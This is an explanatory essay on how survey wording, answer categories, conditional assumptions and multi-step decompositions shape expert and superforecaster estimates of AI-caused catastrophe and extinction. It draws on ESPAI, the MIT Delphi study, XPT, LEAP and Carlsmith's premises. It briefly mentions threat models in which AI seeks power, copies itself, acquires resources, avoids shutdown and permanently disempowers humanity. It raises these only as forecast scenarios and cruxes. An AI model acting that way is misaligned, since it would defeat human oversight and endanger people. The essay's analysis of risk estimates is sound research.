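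People judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can think of ways for it to happen, so listing some of those ways can raise their estimates. This isn't always a mistake. If someone had forgotten about pandemics, the list may bring their answer closer to what they would say after a week of reflection. But a list of ways humanity could survive should lower estimates for the same reason, and survey questions seldom include one.

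The effect of detail can combine with the pull towards an equal split when each route gets its own question. Suppose someone believes the total risk is 0.1%, made up of five separate routes at 0.02% each, but their answer to any question is a weighted average, with 98% of the weight on their belief and 2% on an even split between yes and no. They would answer 1.1% if asked once about the total. They would answer about 1.02% for each route if asked about the five separately, which adds up to 5.1%.

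### Five outcomes in the survey of AI researchers

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the 2023 round of ESPAI. One of its questions asks respondents to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes of advanced AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the last category in 2023 was 5%. (ESPAI also asks about extinction directly, in questions that have no such categories.)

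An equal split would put 20% on each outcome. If all respondents gave that split the same weight, inverting the formula gives the median belief underlying the 5%.

| Weight on the equal split | Median belief behind an answer of 5% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 3.3% |
| 0.2 | 1.3% |
| 0.25 | 0% |

A weight of 0.25, smaller than the one implied by the study of job candidates, would produce the whole 5% from people who thought an extremely bad outcome was impossible. But many survey respondents seem to have been pulled less strongly than that. Grace and colleagues found that 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 48% of these optimists gave at least 5% to extremely bad outcomes. The other 52% gave less than 5%, which they couldn't have done with a weight of 0.25 or more.

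Similarly, 59% of the pessimists gave at least 5% to extremely good outcomes. Grace and colleagues interpret these answers as substantial uncertainty about the long-term value of AI, and they may well be right. A person who is unsure whether AI will go well should put some probability at both ends of the scale. But someone who dislikes leaving a box nearly empty would do the same, and the survey can't distinguish between the two.

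The survey team warned that question wording can greatly influence answers, and for many topics it gave different versions of a question to random groups of respondents. It did not test how much the five categories affected the answers.

### Five levels of harm in the MIT Delphi study

A more recent survey uses five categories for each of 24 risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of this survey, which was led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and included 272 experts from 37 countries. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own.

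For each risk in their field, experts distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of harm in the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Assuming that organisations and governments take no new measures against AI risks, the experts gave catastrophic harm an average probability of at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With practical, cost-effective measures, the average was still above 10% for five risks and at least 5% for all 24.

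The threshold for "catastrophic" is much lower here than in the tournament. The study counts harm as catastrophic if it involves, for example, more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy or privacy. The tournament's threshold was about 800 million deaths, and its AI experts gave a 0.35% chance of that by 2030. The Delphi panel gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities alone. The different definitions could explain most of that gap.

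The equal split is again 20%, so the formula predicts very different effects on different risks. The table applies a weight of 0.2 to the average answers.

| Risk, with no new measures | Average answer | Belief implied by a weight of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 21.9% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 21.3% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 17.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 15.8% |
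| False information | 12.8% | 11.0% |
| Any risk at the 10% line | 10% | 7.5% |
| Any risk at 5% | 5% | 1.3% |

The correction barely changes the highest estimates, because they are already close to the 20% that an equal split across the categories would give. The categories are therefore a poor reason to dismiss these estimates, although a panel with no idea at all would also have answered 20%. The lower estimates would change more, and some of the 18 risks would probably drop below 10%. The finding that all 24 risks stay at 5% or more even with new measures is weak evidence that the experts see each one as a serious route to catastrophe.

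Sharing answers between rounds doesn't solve this problem. It helps when experts disagree because one of them has misread a definition or missed an argument. If they all lean towards an equal split, they will see nothing unusual in one another's answers.

Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that small changes to the definitions of the levels could move a risk across the 10% line. After a pilot, they raised the financial threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. They left the top of the "severe" level at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion now falls between the two levels. They also note that the different kinds of harm within a level may not be equally bad, since a permanent authoritarian regime might be more comparable to 100 million deaths than to one million.

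The list of 24 risks unpacks "catastrophe caused by AI", and some entries are unpacked further. The description of dangerous capabilities mentions deception, weapons development, persuasion, political strategy and four other abilities. This detail may have helped make it the highest-rated risk, or experts may simply worry about it most.

Saeri and colleagues warn against reading their results as a high chance of at least one catastrophe, because they didn't ask about the combined risk and the outcomes are probably correlated. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%. If the risks overlapped completely, it could be as low as 21.5%, the largest figure for any single risk.

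They checked their results against estimates on forecasting platforms and found that the two agreed to within an order of magnitude. That is a loose test for a figure like 10%, since a forecast of 1% would also pass. Like the ESPAI team, they did not test how much the categories affected the answers, for example by asking some of the experts only whether harm would be catastrophic.

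## How much does the answer change when "extinction" becomes "disempowerment" or "catastrophe"?

Estimates of AI risk often cover different levels of harm, as the Delphi study's and the tournament's figures for catastrophe do. A broader outcome should get a higher probability, but how much higher depends on how likely someone thinks the harms short of extinction are.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates four outcomes: a disruption or catastrophe from which humanity recovers, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, permanent disempowerment, and extinction. Under these definitions, disempowerment can happen gradually without an initial disaster, and humanity isn't extinct as long as a small group survives. The paper also points out that showing a loss is permanent takes more evidence than showing it is severe. Someone estimating the chance of disempowerment therefore has to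 judge both how much control people would lose and whether they could ever get it back.

### Three wordings in the survey of AI researchers

ESPAI, the survey of AI researchers, has used three questions about these outcomes, and each respondent gets one at random. The general question is about the probability that "future AI advances" cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The control question has the same outcome but limits the cause to "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third question, which AI Impacts added in 2023, is the general one with a limit of 100 years.

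AI Impacts surveyed researchers for the fourth round in December 2024 and published the results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* in September 2026. According to Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

| Round and question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
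|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, general | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 41% to 50% |
| 2023, inability to control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51.4% |
| 2023, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% to 50% |
| 2024, general | part of the 1,489 below | 10% | 18.3% | at least 50% |
| 2024, all three together | 1,489 | 10% | 18.2% | 51% |

For 2023, Grace and colleagues give the last column as a range, from 41.2% to 51.4% depending on the wording. The 51.4% must belong to the control question, because the other two questions had medians of 5%, so at least half of their respondents gave 5% or less.

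### A part rated above the whole

Losing control of AI is only one way for AI advances to cause extinction or disempowerment. People could also use AI they fully control to design a weapon that kills everyone or to set up a permanent dictatorship. So a consistent person's answer to the control question can't be higher than their answer to the general one. Yet in 2023 the control question had a higher median and mean. It also did in 2022, with much smaller groups, when the median was 10% versus 5% for the general question and the mean was 20.5% versus 15.7%.

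The 2023 result is unlikely to be due to chance. The published standard deviations imply a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points for the difference between the two means. The actual difference of 3.2 points is 2.7 times the standard error, and random assignment alone would produce a difference that large less than once in a hundred surveys.

Because the groups were random, they should have held similar beliefs on average. If every respondent had been consistent and had read both questions as intended, the mean for the control question would have been no higher than the mean for the general one. Some respondents would therefore have contradicted themselves if they had answered both.

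The means also give a rough minimum for how many respondents rated the part above the whole. One person's two answers can't differ by more than 100 points, so an average excess of 3.2 points requires at least 3.2% of respondents to have done so. If their answers typically differed by 10 points, it would take about a third of all respondents. The true share could be higher still, because anyone who worried about weapons or dictators would have rated the whole above the part, reducing the average excess.

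This doesn't show that any particular researcher was inconsistent, since nobody answered both questions. It also can't show whether answers to the general question were too low or answers to the control question were too high.

One possible cause is the effect of detail described earlier. The control question gives respondents a specific way for things to go wrong, while the general question leaves them to think of one themselves. Some respondents may also have read the control question too quickly and taken it to mean "if humans can't control advanced AI, how likely is that to cause extinction?" They would then have assumed the loss of control and estimated only what would follow, so a higher answer would be reasonable. AI Impacts could learn more by giving some respondents both questions and asking them to explain any difference.

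The medians make the effect look bigger than it was. People tend to answer in round numbers. If some answer 5% or less and the rest answer 10% or more, the median jumps from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half are in the higher group, so a small difference in the size of the two groups can double the median.

Between the 2023 and 2024 rounds, the median for the general question doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three wordings, the share answering 10% or more rose from between 44% and 48% to 51%. Researchers became somewhat more worried, but it would be misleading to say their estimate of the risk doubled.

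### How much of the 5% is extinction?

No version of the ESPAI question asks about extinction alone, so we can't tell how much of each answer is for extinction and how much for disempowerment. The ESPAI median is therefore compatible with the extinction estimates of both the tournament's AI experts and its superforecasters. A researcher who answers 5% to the general question would match the experts' 3% if they attributed three-fifths of that risk to extinction, and the superforecasters' 0.38% if they attributed about one-thirteenth of it to extinction.

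In October 2025, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argued in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that the finding holds up under different wordings because four versions of the question got similar answers. This is a fair defence against the charge that one odd phrase produced the result. But all four versions combine extinction with other outcomes. Three add disempowerment, and the fourth, in which respondents divide 100% among five outcomes of advanced AI, has a category for anything "extremely bad", with extinction as an example. We can't infer from their similar answers how people would respond to a question about extinction alone.

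Because the medians were so close, Grace and colleagues suggest that most of the probability given to "extremely bad" outcomes was for extinction or disempowerment. They may be right, but a tendency to spread probability evenly across the five categories could also have produced a median of 5%. Even if they are right, the result doesn't separate extinction from disempowerment. Asking a fourth random group about extinction alone would be a much better test.

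Comparing ESPAI with a different survey that asks only about extinction is a poor way to measure the effect of wording, because the choice of respondents can change the estimates more than the question does. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to an adapted version of the general question from the audience at a Harvard event. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5% and its median was in the 40–60% range, compared with a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5% among AI researchers in 2023.

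The study lists several possible reasons. People had chosen to attend, they answered more than two years later, and they picked from ranges instead of writing a number. The organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" in brackets, which may have led people to imagine a future in which nobody tries to slow AI down. With so many differences at once, the study can't show how much each one mattered.

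### From "extinction or disempowerment" to "extinction"

News coverage often drops "disempowerment" from the ESPAI outcome and mentions only extinction. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the January 2024 headlines about the 2023 round were all variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. AI Impacts contributed to this by leaving disempowerment out of the headline of its own press release, although a summary on its blog kept the phrase "human extinction or similar".

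One article from that month, Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, contains a second mistake. Its opening sentence gives 5% as the chance that AI will "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity", but 5% was the median for the general question. The median for the question about losing control was 10%. The sentence also omits disempowerment, which both questions included.

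Confusion between extinction and disempowerment can be harder to spot when an article gives the question's full wording. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* (roughly, "There is a chance of human extinction, says a former researcher at big AI labs"), published in 2026 by the Czech technology site SMARTmania, covers a series of interviews about AI risk. In them, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. The article then gives the 2024 ESPAI results, a mean of 18% and a median of 10%, as the view of a wider sample. It mentions that the survey question included "permanent serious weakening", but a reader who has just seen two estimates for extinction could easily take the survey result as a third and conclude that Nanda's figure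 is typical of the field.

Estimates of milder harms also get mixed in with estimates of extinction. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, from September 2026, gives AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's 10% chance that AI kills all humans. It then turns to less alarming estimates and gives another 10%, from the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, which it explains is for more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The two percentages are the same, even though extinction would mean thousands of times as many deaths as that threshold. NDTV also presents the second 10% as a single estimate for AI as a whole, when the experts had given at least 10% to each of 18 separate risks.

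In a poll, the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and experts about "humanity's downfall", which it defined broadly as extinction, or a comparable permanent and serious loss of control over the future, caused by advanced AI before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology gave the highest answers, between 60% and 80%. Its headline calls the outcome a possible "AI catastrophe". In the tournament, "catastrophe" includes disasters that most of humanity survives but excludes a loss of control without deaths.

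A report can make clear which outcomes an estimate covers. Portfolio warned readers that the ESPAI figures are not the chance of extinction alone, because the question also covered a lasting and severe loss of power. Another option is to use "existential risk" for outcomes that permanently destroy or drastically reduce humanity's potential, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* does, and to keep "extinction risk" for the death of everyone.

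*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) uses the broader term "existential risk" because the study asked ESPAI's general question of 241 language models from 33 developers. Their median answer was 10.0%, the same as the researchers' median in 2024. Kauk doesn't treat this match as independent support, since the models have probably learned from published polls of experts.

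### From extinction to fifty deaths

Experts and superforecasters have answered the same questions about harms of very different sizes. The table compares three outcomes by 2050. The first two rows come from the tournament, and the third comes from LEAP's ninth wave, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in May and June 2026 and described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

| Harm caused by AI by 2050 | Smallest harm that counts | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' odds divided by superforecasters' |
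|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | fewer than 5,000 people left | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| Catastrophe | more than 10% of people dead within five years | 0.73% | 5% | 7.2 |
| Major harm event | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 70% | 62% | 0.7 |

For the smallest harm the usual order reverses, and the superforecasters are the more worried group.

The third row comes from different people in 2026, so some of the change could be due to who answered or to developments in AI since 2022. But estimates also vary greatly with severity within a single panel. LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1% when told to assume slow progress in AI and 5% when told to assume rapid progress. The same panel gave 62% for the smaller event by the same date.

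The superforecasters' answers change most with severity. Their 70% for the smallest harm is about 2,300 times their estimate for extinction, while the experts' 62% is 56 times theirs. The public gave 1% for AI extinction by 2050 when answering in percentages, and LEAP's public sample gave 35% for the major harm event, only 35 times as much. The medians fit two explanations for the superforecasters' larger change. They may pay closer attention to the exact threshold in a question, or they may believe that disasters usually stop well before they kill everyone.

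The higher figure from superforecasters is less surprising because the question requires so little harm. Many single plane crashes kill more than 50 people, and the event could happen at any time up to the end of 2050. Damage of $100 billion is a much higher bar, nearly five times the $21 billion in cybercrime losses that the FBI recorded for 2025, but either one is enough. On the scale in Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study, 1 to 99 casualties count as "substantial", two levels below "catastrophic", while a loss of just over $100 billion counts as catastrophic. The LEAP question therefore combines a fairly ordinary accident and a huge economic loss in one event, and the probability mostly reflects whichever is more likely.

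The expected causes also differ from those in most stories about extinction. Forecasters most often mentioned cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. If such an event happens, both groups expect a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. A person can expect all of this and still think AI will never try to take control from humans, or will fail if it does, so near agreement about the smaller harm is weak evidence about extinction.

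### Where experts and superforecasters part ways

The tournament's two questions can show more precisely where the groups disagree. Extinction would almost always involve a catastrophe (the death of 10% of people within some five-year period), the exception being a very slow decline. The probability of extinction is therefore roughly the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the probability that a catastrophe goes on to kill nearly everyone. Dividing the median extinction estimate by the median catastrophe estimate gives a rough estimate of that second probability.

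| Date | Group | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | Superforecasters | 0.73% | 0.03% | 4% |
| 2050 | Experts | 5% | 1.1% | 22% |
| 2100 | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| 2100 | Experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |

For 2100, the shares in the last column are surprisingly close, at 18% for superforecasters and 25% for experts. The experts' estimate for extinction is 7.9 times the superforecasters', which is the product of a 5.6-fold difference in the estimates for catastrophe and a 1.4-fold difference in the chance that a catastrophe leads to extinction. On a logarithmic scale, the catastrophe question accounts for about 84% of the gap. The two groups disagree mostly about how likely AI is to kill hundreds of millions of people, and much less about how likely extinction would be after that.

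That isn't true for 2050, when the factors are 6.8 for catastrophe and 5.4 for extinction after a catastrophe. Superforecasters may think that killing nearly everyone takes much more powerful AI than killing a tenth of people, and that such AI is unlikely to exist by then. They may also have picked 0.03% without much basis, as people sometimes do with very small numbers. These factors are ratios of two medians, and the person in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the other. We would need the individual forecasts to know how each participant related the two events.

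### The adversarial collaboration

The closest agreement on a serious harm comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up to the tournament, an adversarial collaboration in which sceptical and concerned participants worked together on a shared set of questions. The concerned group were all experts, and the sceptics were mainly superforecasters. In the institute's written report, the median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% for the concerned group and 0.12% for the sceptics, close to the 25% and 0.1% that Karger mentioned to Rodriguez and Harris.

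Their main task was to look for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change participants' minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. Neither group had moved far towards the other by the end.

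The institute defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as either extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". Collapse meant that before 2100 the world economy would fall below $1 trillion a year or the population would fall below one million, and then stay there for at least a million years. A billion people living forever under the rule of AI would not count if the economy stayed above that threshold. The institute's definition therefore leaves out much of what ESPAI's "extinction or disempowerment" includes, although the two terms sound equally broad.

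The second question covered a much wider set of harms over the next thousand years. One of them, very low self-reported well-being, could occur even if nobody had died and people still ran the government.

| | Sceptics | Concerned group | Gap in percentage points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 20 | 208 |
| Broader harms within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.6 |

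The sceptics' median estimate rose by a factor of 250, while the concerned group's only doubled. But the institute broadened the event and lengthened the period at the same time, so these medians alone can't show which change mattered more.

The longer period is hard to allow for. A thousand years is about 13 times as long as the period from the study in 2023 to 2100. If the risk per year stayed constant, the sceptics' 0.12% would grow to about 1.5% over a thousand years, and the broader set of harms would have to account for the rest of the rise to 30%. The concerned group's 20% would grow to about 95%. They answered 40% even for the broader harms, so they can't have believed that the risk per year stays constant. They presumably expected most of the danger to come when AI first becomes powerful, after which humanity would have either lost or found a way to live with it safely.

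Assuming a constant risk is probably wrong for the sceptics too, for the opposite reason. The institute also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. For a typical sceptic, a question that stops at 2100 ends 350 years before that happens, while a question about the next thousand years includes it. The longer period could therefore account for much more of the rise in the sceptics' estimates than the constant-risk calculation suggests.

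Asking for the chance of existential catastrophe within a thousand years and the chance of the broader harms by 2100 would separate the effect of the longer period from that of the broader outcome. If the sceptics gave a low answer to the first question and a high answer to the second, breadth would explain most of the change. The opposite pattern would point to the longer period. From the two existing answers, we can infer only that a consistent group's medians for both missing questions would lie between 0.12% and 30% for the sceptics, and between 20% and 40% for the concerned group.

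The two groups may also disagree about which harms are likely, even though their totals of 30% and 40% are close. Existential catastrophe by 2100 could account for about half of the concerned group's 40%, but only 1/250 of the sceptics' 30%. A sceptic might be thinking mainly of widespread misery several centuries from now, while a concerned participant might be thinking mainly of extinction within their children's lifetimes.

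## What changes when the question assumes that advanced AI arrives?

An estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 depends on how likely advanced AI is to arrive by then and how likely it is to cause extinction if it arrives. When a question tells people to assume that advanced AI arrives, they estimate only the second probability, which is conditional on arrival. An estimate made without that assumption is unconditional.

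To get from conditional answers to an unconditional one, divide the future into scenarios that cover every possibility and don't overlap. Multiply the probability of each scenario by the risk within it, then add up the results. With two scenarios:

P(extinction) = P(arrival) × P(extinction given arrival) + P(no arrival) × P(extinction given no arrival)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that advanced AI arrives this century, a 5% risk of extinction if it does and a 0.1% risk if it doesn't. Their unconditional estimate should be 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 0.1%, or about 1.1%. A second person who agrees about both risks but puts the chance of arrival at 90% should give an unconditional estimate of about 4.5%. These estimates differ by a factor of about four only because the two people disagree about how likely advanced AI is to arrive this century, but a reader who saw only the estimates could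 think they disagree about how dangerous it is.

### Slow and rapid progress in LEAP

In LEAP's ninth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe under different assumptions about progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

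| AI-caused catastrophe by | Slow progress, median expert | Rapid progress, median expert | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The assumption matters most for the nearest date, perhaps because a catastrophe by 2030 in the slow world would have to come from AI not much better than today's. For the later dates, even a slow start leaves decades in which AI could become dangerous.

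Optimists and pessimists both wrote that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would be large enough to count as a catastrophe. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and prompt protective rules.

The assumption also changes how AI compares with other dangers. The institute divided each expert's estimate for AI by that expert's estimate for all causes. The median share was 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress.

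An unconditional probability is a weighted average of the conditional ones, so it must lie between the lowest and the highest. A LEAP expert who gave the median answers, and whose estimate for moderate progress fell between them, would therefore put the unconditional risk by 2100 between 2% and 10%. Even when told to imagine rapid progress, the typical LEAP expert is less worried than the tournament's AI experts were in 2022, when they gave 12% without any assumption about progress. LEAP recruits economists and policy specialists as well as computer scientists, so the choice of experts may explain the difference better than the question does.

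### Why the scenarios don't add up to one number

LEAP's first wave, in 2025, seems to supply the missing weights. The average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. If the risk by 2100 under moderate progress is between 2% and 10%, the rule gives an unconditional risk between 3.8% and 7.8%.

This calculation would be wrong because the weights are predicted shares of panelists' votes, not probabilities of the scenarios. The institute asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the progress made by then, but it reported the answers as the chance of each scenario.

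*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, a November 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, drew attention to this by comparing the question to an election forecast. A forecaster who expects Joe Biden to win 55% of the vote may think he is 90% likely to win the election, and nobody can work out the second number from the first.

Two panelists could both answer 30% for the slow scenario and mean different things. One is sure that progress will be ambiguous and that about 30% of the panel will call it slow. She sees almost no chance that slow progress will be the most popular choice. The other thinks there is a 30% chance that progress will be so plainly slow that everyone chooses that scenario, and a 70% chance that nobody does. His 30% is an average of the two outcomes, and it also equals his probability of slow progress, unlike hers.

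Even he might not answer 30%. The critic illustrated this by imagining a question about what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a particular Icelandic volcano has erupted since today. The only sensible predictions are close to 0% or 100%, so someone who thinks an eruption is 49% likely might answer 0%, while someone who thinks it is 51% likely might answer 100%.

One of the LEAP report's authors, replying in a personal capacity, defended the use of probabilities. He or she explained that no objective test can show whether progress was "slow", so the institute planned to settle the question by asking the panel, which also let it reward accurate predictions. This defense is partly right, because if people report the average share of the panel they expect to choose a scenario, that number equals the probability that a randomly picked panelist will choose it. But the rule requires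 the probability that the scenario happens, and the two match only if the panel will be nearly unanimous.

By 2 December 2025 the institute had changed the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

The critic originally objected that respondents had no option for less progress than the slow scenario. In that scenario, by the end of 2030, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. The report's author answered that "best matching" covers anything slower, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. If so, people who disagreed about what AI could already do were imagining different futures under "slow progress", and a median risk given slow progress combines estimates for those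 different futures.

In the eighth wave, the institute did ask for a probability. Panelists estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of them will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI here means AI that beats a top professional at nearly all non-physical work. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' median was 80%. The experts also gave the year they expected this to happen if it happens at all, and the median was 2050. Because that year is conditional, an expert who gave both median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40%, half of 80%.

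### Dividing the tournament's estimates by the chance of arrival

The XPT's experts and superforecasters might agree about how dangerous advanced AI would be and disagree mainly about whether it will arrive. The organisers asked for the probability that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on AI risk, would affirm by a given date that AGI exists. If AI can't cause extinction before AGI arrives, dividing a group's extinction estimate by its estimate for AGI's arrival gives the group's implied risk of extinction if AGI arrives.

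*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters gave AGI a 1% chance of arriving by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and about 75% by 2100. The AI experts gave 9% by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, and 46% by 2050, but only five answered. For 2100, the table uses the median of about a dozen experts from all fields.

| By | AGI: superforecasters | AGI: experts | Extinction given AGI: superforecasters | Extinction given AGI: experts | Ratio before dividing | Ratio after |
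|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1% | 9% | 0.01% | 0.22% | 200 | 22 |
| 2050 | 20.5% | 46% | 0.15% | 2.4% | 37 | 16 |
| 2100 | 75% | 86% | 0.51% | 3.5% | 7.9 | 6.9 |

On a logarithmic scale, different expectations about AGI's arrival account for about 41% of the gap between the two groups' extinction estimates for 2030, 22% for 2050 and only 7% for 2100. Both groups thought AGI would probably exist by the end of the century, so the main reason they disagreed about extinction by 2100 can't be that the superforecasters thought AGI would never arrive.

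They could still have disagreed about how early AGI would come, which the division doesn't account for. If one person expects AGI in 2050 and another in 2095, both expect it by 2100, but the first forecast leaves fifty years for things to go wrong and the second leaves five.

### Asking for the conditional risk directly

After the tournament, between November 2022 and February 2023, the organisers sent participants a survey that told them to assume advanced AI had arrived by 2070. In one version, advanced AI meant AGI, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or an equally profound transformation of the world. In the other, it meant transformative AI, defined as a year in which the world economy is more than 15% larger than in any earlier year. The first row of the table gives the tournament estimates of only those who answered this survey, so its figures differ from the 0.38%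 and 3% for all participants.

| Extinction | Superforecasters (78) | AI experts (21 to 23) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 9.0 |
| By 2100, AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6.3 |
| By 2100, transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3.1 |
| By 2200, AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.4 |
| By 2200, transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

Measured in log-odds, assuming AGI by 2070 narrows the gap for 2100 by about a sixth, and assuming transformative AI narrows it by about half. The second figure is close to the guess of one participating superforecaster, who attributed roughly half of the disagreement about AI's impact this century to disagreement about how powerful AI would become. In percentage points, though, assuming AGI widens the gap from 1.8 to 5.

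Extending the deadline to 2200 brought the groups' estimates closer still. The superforecasters' estimates tripled, while the experts' rose by only one or two percentage points. Part of the original disagreement may therefore have been about how long a disaster would take after advanced AI arrived.

The tournament asked about extinction caused by AI, but the later survey told people to assume that AGI had arisen by 2070 and then asked for the probability of "human extinction" without naming a cause. The conditional medians of 1% and 6% happen to equal the tournament's medians for extinction from all causes. People who had just imagined AGI probably had AI in mind, but some may have included nuclear war and pandemics. If they did, part of the superforecasters' rise from 0.225% to 1% comes from counting other causes, not from assuming AGI.

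### Why dividing medians is only approximate

These direct answers can be used to check the method of dividing by the probability of arrival. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives the median probability of transformative AI by 2070 as 3.75% among superforecasters and 16% among experts. Dividing the superforecasters' unconditional risk of 0.225% by 3.75% gives a risk of 6% given arrival, and dividing the experts' 2% by 16% gives 12.5%. When the organisers asked for the conditional risk, the answers were 1% for superforecasters and 3% for experts.

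The division fails badly here because it puts all the risk in worlds where transformative AI arrives by 2070. AI could also arrive in 2080 and cause extinction by 2100, or kill everyone without first producing a year of 15% growth. For a superforecaster who gave all three median answers, worlds with transformative AI by 2070 would account for only 0.04 percentage points of the 0.225% risk. The other worlds would account for more than four-fifths of the risk because the forecaster thought them much more likely.

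Medians also create a separate problem, even when the assumption about arrival is correct. For example, three people might give estimates that follow the rule exactly, with no risk unless AI arrives.

| | Chance of arrival | Risk given arrival | Unconditional risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Second person | 50% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Third person | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Median | 50% | 10% | 2% |

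Dividing the median unconditional risk by the median chance of arrival gives 4%, but the median risk given arrival is 10%. The figures differ because each median comes from a different person. Researchers can avoid this problem by doing the division for each person and then taking the median, as the Forecasting Research Institute did for AI's share of catastrophic risk. Under rapid progress, the median share was 67%. Dividing the medians, 10% for AI and 15% for all causes, gives the same result, but researchers can't know in advance whether the two methods will agree that closely.

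### Splitting the risk into six steps

A question that assumes advanced AI arrives splits the risk into two parts: the probability that it arrives and the risk if it does. Some forecasters use more parts. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith split the existential risk from AI by 2070 into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

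| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands its situation | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build versions that don't seek power in unintended ways than versions that do but still seem attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
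| This grows until AI permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Separate estimates let readers see where they disagree. Someone who accepts everything except the third premise can change that number and recalculate. But the result is quite sensitive to small changes. If each of the first five probabilities were ten points higher, the product would be 12%, and if each were ten points lower, it would be 1.8%. Those results differ by a factor of 6.6, nearly as much as the estimates of the experts and superforecasters in the tournament. Yet two people whose answers were twenty points apart on each of those five premises might not feel that they disagreed strongly.

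Critics of this method worry that a long chain of steps makes the final estimate too low. People are reluctant to write 97% or 99% for a step, and each lower number reduces the final estimate. They may also forget to take the earlier steps into account. If AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power, attempts to control it have gone badly, which should raise the estimate for the next step. The final estimate also leaves out any risk from AI that doesn't follow these six steps.

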